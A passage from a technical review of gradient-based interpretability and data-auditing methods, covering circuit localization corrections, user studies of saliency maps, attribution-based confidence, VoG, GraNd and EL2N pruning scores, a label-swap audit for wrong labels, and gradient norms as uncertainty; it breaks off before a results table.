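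### When the exact effect is the wrong target

All these corrections treat the effect of changing one component as the ground truth. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) dispute this choice in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Suppose an attention head divides its weight evenly between two positions that hold the same information. Suppressing either position's score makes the softmax shift the weight to the other, so the output stays the same, an effect they call attention self-repair. Suppressing both scores would change the output.

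The gradient vanishes for the same reason. If sⱼ is the weight on position j, aⱼ its score before the softmax, and gⱼ the derivative of the model's output z with respect to the weight, then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When all the positions with substantial weight contribute the same information, their values of g are equal, so the differences cancel and the slope is close to zero even though the output depends heavily on the positions as a group. The linear estimate is correct here, unlike in the saturated softmax, because changing one score has no effect. Exact patching of single components would also miss the group's effect.

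Edin and colleagues address this with GIM, a method that changes the backward pass. GIM computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which spreads the weight over more positions so that the differences no longer all cancel. It also holds the scaling factor in the normalisation layers constant, because otherwise weakening one component amplifies the rest. Finally, it corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if X = 3 and the model multiplies 4X by 5X, the product is 180, but gradient times input gives 360, so the gradient has to be halved to get the right total.

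Edin and colleagues report that GIM achieves the best results on the circuit track of the *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025). This track scores methods by how well they find circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that together account for a behaviour. The test keeps the circuit, replaces all other activations with those from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues found that, among the methods they tested, attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to remove did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition on the same benchmark.

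However, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks by Zhang and Wang's measure. On IOI with GPT-2, its error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. The two results are compatible because GIM deliberately changes the gradient so that it no longer estimates the effect of a single change, which is the effect Zhang and Wang score it on.

Other methods change the backward pass while keeping exact patching as the target. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with propagation coefficients, which come from rules for passing relevance back from the output. In tests on IOI, it approximated the exact effects better than attribution patching did, mainly in the MLP layers, which process each position separately, and in the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead change the path of Integrated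 Gradients in *EAP-GP*. For one connection in GPT-2, they found that the gradient was almost zero over the first and last fifths of the straight line between the two activations. Flat stretches don't distort the exact integral, because the output doesn't change there, but they waste some of the evaluation points when the integral is estimated from only five. Using a path that adapts to the model's gradients improved the faithfulness of the resulting circuits by up to 17.7% on individual datasets.

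The choice of method still affects which components appear important. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extends the benchmark to individual neurons and to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into more interpretable parts. It also introduces its own method, whose ranking of the components differs from those of existing methods mostly in the MLP layers. A finding that depends on a particular MLP layer being important therefore needs support from an exact intervention.

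## Whether a saliency map shows that a prediction is wrong

A saliency map is faithful if it marks the parts of the input that the model used, which it can do even when the prediction is wrong. For example, a classifier might mistake one breed of black and tan dog for another because of its coat. A faithful map would mark the coat, where a person would also look to name the breed, so the map would seem reasonable even though the answer is wrong.

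A correct prediction can also come with an odd explanation. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a classifier for reviews with randomly assigned labels. Every grammatical article was changed to "the" in one class and "a" in the other, so only the articles could be used to predict the label. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have used them, yet they received only 8.6% of its attention, close to their 7.9% share of all words. Attention weights are not gradients, but the example shows why a strange explanation is weak evidence of an error.

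A saliency map can indicate that a prediction is wrong only if maps for wrong predictions tend to differ from maps for correct ones in a way that people or a program can detect.

### Accepting or rejecting a single prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to decide whether a classifier's label was right. Each user saw a photograph, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence, and judged 30 test images. One group saw nothing else, while each of the others received one additional aid:

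- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score
- a map from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object and ignores the classifier
- the three most similar training images from the predicted class

About half the users judged general ImageNet photographs and the rest judged dog breeds. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

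| Additional aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Conspicuous object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on ImageNet and did about as well as the map unrelated to the classifier. If users had learned something from Grad-CAM about how the classifier reached its answer, we would expect Grad-CAM to outperform the unrelated map by more.

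The test was deliberately hard. A third of the images had correct labels, a third were natural errors and a third were adversarial, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group managed on the dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for natural images with correct and wrong labels in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, a program that accepted every label above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for users who saw only the label and confidence. Users with maps beat the program by about 6 to 8 points, but that range includes the map that ignores the classifier, so the extra gain need not come from insight into the model. On natural dog photographs, users with maps did worse than the program.

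The heatmaps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong, which would explain why they helped so little. On adversarial dog images, every kind of visual aid tended to make users agree with the wrong label. Expertise did not obviously help either. Five machine-learning researchers using Grad-CAM scored 68.0%, while six who saw similar training images scored 76.7%, though the groups are too small for a precise comparison.

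Users in this study could also rely on what they knew about the objects. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) prevented this in *HIVE* by hiding the class names. They recruited 50 people online for each combination of method and task. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its map and rated how confident they were that it was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for a classifier of 200 bird species, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. If right and wrong predictions were equally common, participants would have judged 52.6% of the bird predictions and 57.8% of the ImageNet ones correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

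In another task, participants saw four candidate classes for one image, each with its own map, and had to pick both the true class and the class that the classifier had predicted. The two questions test correctness and faithfulness separately.

| Grad-CAM, four options | Found the true class | Found the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, classifier right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Birds, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
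| ImageNet, classifier right | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, classifier wrong | 30.0% | 35.6% |

When the bird classifier was wrong, participants could often tell from the maps which class it had chosen, but they identified the true class only about as often as by guessing. Their 71.2% accuracy when the classifier was right may also have come from picking the class it seemed to favour, since that class was then the correct answer.

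Participants still valued the explanations. Across all the methods tested, they would prefer a model without explanations for low-risk uses only if it were 6.2% more accurate, and for high-risk uses only if it were 10.9% more accurate.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. The criticism concerns methods that compare an image with learned example patches, but it could also apply to the confidence ratings for Grad-CAM. It applies less to the four-way choice, where each answer is either right or wrong. A more serious limitation is that the participants were not bird experts. Someone who knows which markings distinguish two species might notice that a map highlights the wrong ones.

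### Using the map to test the prediction

A program can use a map without judging whether it looks reasonable. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, use attributions to decide which parts of an input to change, and then measure how often the prediction survives. Their attribution-based confidence, or ABC, works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution Aⱼ for each input feature xⱼ, for example with Integrated Gradients and a baseline of zero.
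2. Divide each attribution by the value of its feature and take the absolute value, |Aⱼ/xⱼ|.
3. Divide these numbers by their sum, so that they become probabilities.
4. Make many copies of the input, setting features to the baseline with these probabilities.
5. Run the classifier on the copies. The confidence is the fraction that keep the original label.

Suppose an input has three features with values 2, 1 and 4 and attributions 3.0, 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing each attribution by its feature's value gives 1.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which normalize to probabilities of 0.79, 0.16 and 0.05. If each copy changes one feature, and the label changes only when the first feature does, the confidence is 0.21, compared with 0.67 if features were chosen uniformly at random. Using the attributions makes the test stricter because it targets the features on which the prediction seems to depend.

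The published algorithm does not specify how many features to change in each copy. Because the probabilities sum to one, independent draws would change one feature per copy on average, which is very little for a large photograph. The paper's illustration masks 0.2% and 4% of the attributions. It shows a sailing boat with an adversarial patch, a small printed image that makes the classifier output the label "banana". Masking the highest attributions often restores the original label. *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, a poster on the method, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on images with such patches.

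With a zero baseline, the division in step 2 undoes the multiplication in Integrated Gradients and leaves the average slope. Jha and colleagues argue that this ratio approximates the model's sensitivity near the input, but in their proof they drop a term containing second derivatives. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, found the result suspicious because Integrated Gradients is designed to give credit to saturated features. The objection is sound, because in the earlier one-input example of saturation the ratio is 0.5 but the local slope is 0. The method may not need the theorem, though, because step 4 moves features all the way to the baseline, and the average slope is more relevant than the local slope for a move that large.

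When Jha and colleagues rotated handwritten digits from 0 to 50 degrees, ABC confidence fell along with accuracy. Confidence exceeded 0.85 for 70% of ordinary digits, but for only 19% of clothing images and 26% of letter images, which the digit classifier was not trained on. It was also low for most adversarial images. These tests used unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, so they do not establish how well ABC detects ordinary mistakes. ABC may give low confidence to a correct prediction that depends on one small detail, or high confidence to a wrong prediction that survives many changes to the input.

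The main competitor to ABC was a calibrated scaling model, which uses labelled held-out examples to convert logits into more realistic probabilities. Jha and colleagues compared the two on digits rotated by 50 degrees. The same reviewer remained unsure that ABC was better than Platt scaling, a standard method of this kind, and pointed out that most developers have held-out data anyway. The reviewer had also asked for the AUROC for identifying misclassified examples, which the published paper does not report.

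The experiments also did not isolate the contribution of the attributions. Plain gradients did worse than Integrated Gradients, which did slightly worse than DeepSHAP, another attribution method, so the choice of features seems to matter. But the experiments had no control that changed randomly chosen features. Without this forward-only baseline, one can't tell how much of the performance comes from the attributions and how much from altering the input and watching the label. Another reviewer doubted that attributions help much on ImageNet, where they look spread out over the image. Jha and colleagues plot ImageNet attributions concentrated on a small share of features, but they don't compare changing those features with changing random ones.

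*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes ABC as a conservative estimate of how the prediction would fare if every feature were equally likely to change. That description holds only if the attributions correctly represent each feature's contribution, which the paper notes "would need to be justified".

### Recognising a defective model

Maps might be more useful for judging a whole model, because a user can compare several maps and look for a pattern. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs alongside the model's predicted breeds and maps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale,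 from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

The five conditions used four models. One was sound, one had random weights in its last layer, one was trained on random labels, and one was trained on images in which each breed always appeared against its own background, such as beagles in a canyon. In the fifth condition, the sound model received images of breeds that were not in its training data.

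Participants rejected the models with random weights or labels and the model shown unknown breeds, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong and rarely because of the maps. Checking the predictions works only when users know the breeds, so it doesn't help someone who consults a model because they don't know the answer.

The model that had learned the backgrounds was a better test of the maps, because its test images had the same backgrounds and its labels gave less away. The mean ratings depended on the type of map:

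| Map | Sound model | Model that learned backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants clearly preferred the sound model when they saw plain gradients or SmoothGrad, but rated the defective model slightly higher when they saw Integrated Gradients. Many reported that the defective model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Everyone saw maps, so the study can't show how people would have rated the models from the predictions alone.

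The researchers also compared maps directly, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs with 10% of the training labels flipped. For a mislabelled training image, this network's map closely resembled the map from a network trained with the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would have been little help to someone looking for labelling mistakes.

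Saliency maps can also look alike despite real differences. For images of clothing, gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and from one trained on digits had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70, but their pixel rankings were practically uncorrelated. Perhaps the maps looked alike because both followed the outline of the object.

### Shortcuts, suspected and unsuspected

The best defence of saliency maps is that they can expose a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues tested gradients on a similar case in 2020, training a network on birds against a sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The network could then sort pictures of the empty backgrounds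 with 97% accuracy, confirming that it had learned the shortcut. Its gradient maps marked the background, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.62 to a mask covering only the background and 0.83 to a mask that also accounted for the network's response to the background alone.

In this case the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know where to look. They added a hospital tag to the hand radiographs of one age group, so that a network learned to estimate age from the tag, and repeated the experiment with knee radiographs and dog photographs. To check whether each network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated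 with the tag. Predictions switched more than 85% of the time for the networks they called spurious and less than 10% of the time for the sound ones.

They then used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to measure how closely the maps of tagged images matched an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method should give a high SSIM for the network that relies on the tag and a low one for the network that doesn't.

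| Task | Gradient, relies on tag | Gradient, sound | Integrated Gradients, relies on tag | Integrated Gradients, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand radiographs | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee radiographs | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag better for the network that didn't rely on it than for the one that did. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, and a user who trusted the map would often wrongly conclude that the network relied on the tag.

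A saliency map can't highlight the tag if none of the images a user inspects contains it. The gradient maps of the two networks differed on untagged hand radiographs, with an SSIM of only 0.37, but a user normally has only one network and nothing to compare it with. The methods also had difficulty with a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Some real shortcuts may be just as hard to see. The paper mentions a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which need not correspond to any visible object in the image.

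A study with 200 participants gave a similar result. The researchers warned some participants that the models might rely on spurious signals. Among those who weren't warned, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the defective dog-breed model a median rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions. The maps made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who were warned, the median for SmoothGrad was still 3. The only group that clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept.

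*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. It cites work on text by Bastings and colleagues, who found that success depends on the attribution method, the task and the kind of shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend that users who already suspect a visible shortcut compute the map on inputs that contain it, for the class associated with it. Networks that don't rely on the shortcut can produce the same highlights, so users then need to test the suspicion directly, for example by adding the shortcut to other images and counting how many predictions change. That test requires only forward passes, so the gradient helps only in choosing what to test.

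## Changes in gradients during training as a sign of difficult or mislabelled examples

Researchers usually compute saliency maps from a network's final weights, and the map for a wrong prediction can look as reasonable as the map for a correct one. Gradients recorded during training provide more information. A network learns some examples within a few epochs (passes through the training data) and others only near the end, so the gradients for one example may soon settle while those for another stay large or keep changing. Researchers have used both the size of the gradients and how much they change to rank examples by difficulty, though such a ranking may not also identify errors.

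### How Variance of Gradients works

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, propose a score called VoG, which measures how much an image's input gradient changes during training:

1. Save the network's weights at several points during training. Each saved copy is a checkpoint.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the input gradient of the logit for the true or the predicted class, and average it over the colour channels to get one number per pixel.
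3. For each pixel, compute the variance of these numbers across the checkpoints.
4. Average the variances over all pixels.
5. Subtract the mean score of the image's class and divide by that class's standard deviation.

Suppose two images of the same class have two pixels each, and there are three checkpoints.

| | Gradient at the three checkpoints | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Image A, pixel 1 | 2.0, 2.3, 1.7 | 0.06 |
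| Image A, pixel 2 | −1.0, −1.0, −1.0 | 0 |
| Image B, pixel 1 | 0.5, −0.4, 1.1 | 0.38 |
| Image B, pixel 2 | −0.3, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.14 |

For the first pixel of image B, the mean is 0.4, the differences from it are 0.1, −0.8 and 0.7, and the average of their squares is 0.38. Averaging over pixels gives 0.03 for A and 0.26 for B. If the class has a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the final scores are −2.6 and 2.0. Image B ranks as more difficult even though A has larger gradients, because VoG measures change and not size. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the square root of the number of checkpoints instead of the number itself, but this rescales all scores equally and the last step cancels it.)

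Agarwal and colleagues expect difficult examples to have a higher variance of gradients (VoG) because their losses keep causing updates to the weights. This argument is indirect, so the case for VoG rests on experiments. VoG uses the gradient of a logit with respect to pixels, while weight updates use the gradient of the loss with respect to weights. A logit's gradient can also change because all the logits grow during training, or because of a shared term that has no effect on the prediction.

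In the simplest experiment, a small network learned to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The points with the highest VoG lay closest to the decision boundary. But the network classified every test point correctly, so a high score here indicated closeness to the boundary rather than an error.

### Error rates and baselines for VoG

Agarwal and colleagues then trained networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The networks misclassified 23.3% of the test images in ImageNet, 10.4% in CIFAR-10 and 33.1% in CIFAR-100. On all three datasets, the error rate rose with VoG, though the trend was weaker on CIFAR-10. The tenth of images with the lowest scores were misclassified less often than average, and the tenth with the highest scores were misclassified most often. Images with low scores tended to show a centred object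 against a plain background, while those with high scores were often cluttered, cropped or taken from unusual angles.

Whether images with high variance of gradients (VoG) have more or fewer errors than average depends on when VoG is measured during training. With checkpoints from the first three epochs, they had fewer errors, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the network still learning the easy examples. With checkpoints from the last three epochs, they had more. On the CIFAR datasets, this reversal appeared only when the researchers used a lower learning rate at the start of training. Interpreting a high VoG therefore requires knowing which checkpoints were used and how the network was trained.

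VoG does not require true labels at test time. On ImageNet, scores computed with the predicted label showed the same rise in errors. However, the paper does not compare VoG with a forward-only baseline for detecting these errors. Error rates also tend to be higher for images with a low maximum softmax probability, so a rising error rate alone does not show that the gradients add useful information.

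The paper does make this comparison for OOD detection, using three networks trained on CIFAR-10 and five sets of unfamiliar images. On average, VoG's AUROC was 2.6 points higher than that of the maximum softmax probability. It was 6.2 points higher for a WideResNet and 3.0 points higher for a ResNet-18, but 1.4 points lower for a DenseNet.

ImageNet-O is a harder test because its images were chosen to make classifiers confidently wrong. They show objects from outside ImageNet's classes, so every prediction on them is wrong. VoG did little to expose these mistakes. When Agarwal and colleagues ranked these images by VoG along with others, 30% of them fell in the top quarter of scores and 24% in the bottom quarter, while an uninformative score would put 25% in each.

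### GraNd and EL2N

GraNd measures the size of a gradient instead of its change over time. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as the expected L2 norm of the parameter gradient of the loss, computed with the example's label y:

GraNd(x, y) = E‖∇_w L(x, y)‖₂

The expectation E averages over training runs with different starting weights and data orderings, and Paul and colleagues use ten runs. They show that leaving an example out of a training step changes how fast the loss on any other example falls, and that this change is at most a constant times the omitted example's gradient norm. An example with a small norm therefore has little influence at that step. A large norm allows more influence but doesn't guarantee it, because the gradients of several examples may cancel.

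EL2N is a forward-only relative of GraNd. It keeps only the difference between the output probabilities and the one-hot label:

EL2N(x, y) = E‖p − y‖₂

The two scores rank examples similarly if the parameter gradients of the different logits are roughly perpendicular and similar in length for all examples. For a network that outputs (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), p − y has a length of 0.13 if the label is the first class and 1.29 if it is the second. The maximum length is √2, about 1.41.

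Paul and colleagues tested the scores by pruning, which means discarding the examples with the lowest scores and training a new network on the rest. Using EL2N scores from early in training, they could discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and a quarter of CIFAR-100 with a loss of 1% at most. When they discarded much more, accuracy dropped sharply, possibly because the remaining difficult examples no longer covered the whole range of images. GraNd scores from a few epochs into training also worked, but EL2N, which approximates GraNd using only a forward pass, worked better.

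The labels were essential. Paul and colleagues tried three variants that don't use them, two based on the gradients of the logits and one on the distance between the output probabilities and an even split. None was significantly better than discarding images at random.

### The failed replication at initialisation

The original version of the paper also reported that GraNd could select useful examples before any training had taken place. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this result. He explains what the score measures at that stage using a linear classifier, whose gradient is (p − y)xᵀ. With random weights and ten classes, each probability is typically about 0.1, so the length of p − y is about

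√(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) = 0.95

whatever the label is. The gradient norm is then 0.95 times the length of the input vector, and the score merely ranks images by the size of their pixel values. In deeper networks, Kirsch found that GraNd at initialisation did correlate strongly with this input norm. Neither of them selected better training sets than random choice.

The cause was a bug in Flax, the software library used in the original experiments. Flax treated a request for checkpoint 0 as if no number had been given and loaded the latest checkpoint instead, so the scores attributed to untrained networks came from later in training. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

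Kirsch did reproduce the results for trained networks. EL2N scores computed at epoch 20 of 200 matched the reported pruning performance, and GraNd scores from the same epoch performed similarly. Both scores correlated strongly with the number of times a network "forgets" an example, which means classifying it correctly at one point in training and incorrectly later.

### Four causes of a high score

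A gradient can stay large or keep changing for at least four reasons, which call for different responses:

- A hard example has the correct label but resembles another class. It may help the network place its decision boundary.
- A wrong label conflicts with the content of the example, so someone should correct or remove it.
- A rare case has the correct label but few similar examples in the training set. The remedy is to collect more of them.
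- The optimiser adds noise of its own, because it starts from random weights and estimates each update from a small random batch of data.

Averaging over several runs reduces noise from the optimiser. For GraNd at initialisation, Paul and colleagues found that scores from a single run had a rank correlation of only about 0.75 with the ten-run average. Agarwal and colleagues report that VoG is very stable, with an average standard deviation of 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ across ten runs on CIFAR-10, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores differ between images. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) compared rankings across runs and found that those based on gradients were less consistent than those based on the network's outputs.

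Averaging does not help separate the other three causes. EL2N depends only on the probabilities and the label, so an output of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) with a label of the second class gives 1.29 whether the label is wrong or the image is an unusual member of the second class that the network has misjudged.

When Paul and colleagues kept only 40% of CIFAR-10, the best subset excluded the 500 or so images with the highest scores. After they randomised 10% of the labels, the best subset excluded more. But when they kept half of the original data, excluding the highest-scoring images no longer helped. These images evidently include both harmful and useful examples, and Paul and colleagues suggest using a validation set to find out how many to exclude.

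VoG separates wrong labels from correct ones only weakly. Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a network until it fitted all of them. The shuffled examples had a mean VoG of 0.85 (standard deviation 0.75), compared with 0.62 (0.54) for the rest. The difference is statistically significant, but with 50,000 images even a small difference would be. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.60, and the same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives 0.63. These estimates are rough because the true distributions may be skewed.

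Seedat and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 13 scores in more than 14,000 experimental setups. They planted known difficulties, such as wrong labels, images from an unrelated dataset, and images they had shifted or enlarged to make them atypical. Scores that track the network's confidence during training did best overall. GraNd did well when few examples were affected, but when there were more it fell behind simpler scores that needed less computation. Random labelling mistakes were easier to detect than plausible ones, such as a car labelled as a truck. As Seedat and colleagues acknowledge, none of these scores shows which kind of difficulty a dataset contains.

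### Rare classes and noisy gradients in language data

*Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (Anand, Tan and Minakova, 2023) adapts VoG to text by computing gradients with respect to token embeddings instead of pixels, using the true label. On the SNLI dataset of sentence pairs, discarding the examples with low VoG gave better accuracy than discarding the same number at random. The other scores the paper tested, including EL2N, gave no such gain.

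The benefit did not carry over to a dataset with a rare class. In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) trained the language model BERT to detect sexist posts, using 23,541 examples, 20% of them labelled sexist. Discarding half the data at random had little effect on performance, and pruning by EL2N or VoG was generally no better than random pruning. Discarding the hardest examples by VoG appeared to help at high pruning rates, but the margin of error was large. Discarding more than 30% of the easiest examples was worse than random pruning.

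An example can also easily get a high EL2N score because it is rare rather than difficult. When Bandyopadhyay and colleagues discarded more than a quarter of the data, starting with the highest EL2N scores, they removed most of the sexist posts and left the classifier with few examples of what it was supposed to detect. The two highest-scoring posts were both labelled sexist and both scored about 1.41, almost the maximum. The label fits one, a misspelled comment on the looks of female Trump supporters, but is debatable for the other, a vulgar insult aimed at a male politician, and the scores do not reflect this difference.

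Gradient norms in language-model training logs are even harder to connect to individual examples, because each norm is usually computed over a whole batch. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) examines the logs of 32 training runs of small bilingual models and flags any update whose gradient norm is more than five times the median of the previous 100. It found 4,089 such spikes in 11.6 million updates, and the largest norm was 385. The paper suggests that small batches may have contributed to the high norms, so a spike alone is not evidence that the batch contained bad data.

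*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model had lower gradient norms when trained on safe data than when trained on risky financial advice, and suggests that the model may resist becoming misaligned. But the risky answers may have been harder to predict, which would also produce larger gradients. Comparing the norms at equal loss would help separate the two explanations.

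Averages can hide large gradients as well. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) computes a gradient for each example in a dataset of corrected machine translations. The average gradient of 82 style corrections had a norm of only 1.21, although typical norms for individual examples were between 8.1 and 10.3. The paper suggests that the corrections pull the model in different directions. But they need not conflict to produce a small average, since the average of 82 unrelated gradients with a norm of 9 would have a norm of about 9/√82, or 1.0. The analysis used only one checkpoint and one random seed.

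### Wrong labels that the model has already learned

Wrong labels can do much more damage than other flaws in training data. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 40% of the labels in a sentiment task reduced the accuracy of a small Qwen2 model from 94.4% to 57.7%, while adding typing errors to 40% of the inputs left it at 94.2%.

A gradient norm can reveal such labels only until the model has learned them. Suppose an image has the second class as its wrong label, and the network eventually outputs (0.02, 0.97, 0.01). The length of p − y is now 0.04, so the loss gradient is also likely to be small, just as it would be for a correct label. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this effect on networks that had fitted almost all their wrong labels. They also tested a method of their own, the label-swap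 audit, which uses the pattern of the gradient and ignores its size:

1. Compute the gradient for some of the weights, take absolute values and divide by their sum. A gradient of (0.002, −0.006, 0.002) becomes (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), as would a gradient a thousand times larger.
2. Average these patterns over all examples with the same label to get a typical pattern for each class.
3. Find the other class whose typical pattern the example most resembles, and recompute the example's pattern with that class as the label.
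4. Flag the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old one fitted the original class. The fit is the similarity to that class's typical pattern minus the similarity to the closest competing one.

The gradient of a weight matrix combines activations, which depend on the image, with error signals, which depend on the label. An image of a cat labelled "dog" has activations typical of cats but error signals typical of dogs. Relabelling it "cat" makes the two consistent.

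The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong labels from correct ones. About 40% of the image labels and 38% of the news labels were wrong, all of them mistakes by human annotators. TracIn, included for comparison, adds up an example's influence on its own loss over several checkpoints.

| Score | Images, vision transformer | News, RoBERTa | News, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, final model | 0.757 | 0.550 | 0.654 |
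| Gradient norm, final model | 0.748 | 0.541 | 0.652 |
| Label-swap, final model | 0.965 | 0.765 | 0.775 |
| TracIn, several checkpoints | 0.934 | 0.845 | 0.838 |

The gradient norm was no better than the loss, which requires only a forward pass. The label-swap score was much better than both. On the images, the audit flagged 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags were correct. It found a smaller share of the wrong labels on text. In most of the tests on three other language tasks, where about 40% of the labels were wrong, it flagged only 1% to 12% of the examples once the models had fitted them.

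The audit also provides evidence that a backward pass can add information. When Li and colleagues used only the last layer's gradient, which depends only on the output probabilities and the feature vector h, the average AUROC over 11 image settings was 0.957 after two epochs but 0.654 at the end of training. With gradients from the last four blocks of the network, it was still 0.958 at the end. Part of this advantage may come from the activations in those blocks, which Li and colleagues argue change less than the final features when the network fits a wrong label. None of the forward-only scores in the comparison used these earlier activations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the error signals contributed.

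Forward-only methods can also match the audit if they use more than the final model. On the same images, the plain loss after two epochs had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.965 for the audit at the end of training. Confident learning, which checks each label against the predictions of a model that has not seen that example, had an average AUROC of 0.969 over the 11 settings, compared with 0.958 for the audit, but the difference was not statistically significant. Confident learning also required training four more models, which took about 100 times as much computation as the audit.

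Comparing an example with a specific alternative label helps distinguish mislabelled examples from hard ones, but only after enough training. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which Li and colleagues treat as correct, the audit flagged 9.0% of the examples after two epochs and 1.0% after 40. Most of the early flags were probably examples the network had not yet learned. The audit could still flag a rare, correctly labelled image if its gradient pattern resembled that of another class.

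### From auditing data to checking predictions

These scores are easier to use on a dataset than on the predictions of a deployed model. VoG can score a new input using its predicted label, but only if someone has kept the checkpoints, and each checkpoint requires a forward and backward pass. Agarwal and colleagues found that three checkpoints were enough, which makes this feasible for a developer but not for a user who has only the final weights.

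GraNd, EL2N and the label-swap audit all depend on the label supplied with each example. In a data audit, the aim is to check that label. A live prediction has no such label, and if the predicted class were used instead, GraNd and EL2N would miss mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

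## Gradient norms computed with the predicted label, in classifiers and object detectors

*Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2018) proposes using a classifier's predicted label in place of the missing true label. The method backpropagates the resulting loss to the weights and measures the gradient without updating them. A large gradient means that the weights would have to change a lot to fit the predicted label. The paper calls this "re-learning stress" and interprets it as uncertainty.

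The method works on any trained classifier and requires one backward pass per input. It also provides a measurement for every layer, whereas softmax probabilities describe only the output.

### The test on handwritten digits

Oberdiek and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Each network had three convolutional layers and an output layer, was trained on 60,000 digits, and classified 200,000 others. The networks differed in their starting weights and in which digits they were trained on.

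The researchers summarised the gradient for each test image with several statistics, including its L1 and L2 norms and its smallest and largest entries. They measured how well each statistic separated misclassified digits from correctly classified ones. They also gave the networks letters, small photographs converted to grey, and random noise, for which any digit is a wrong answer. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

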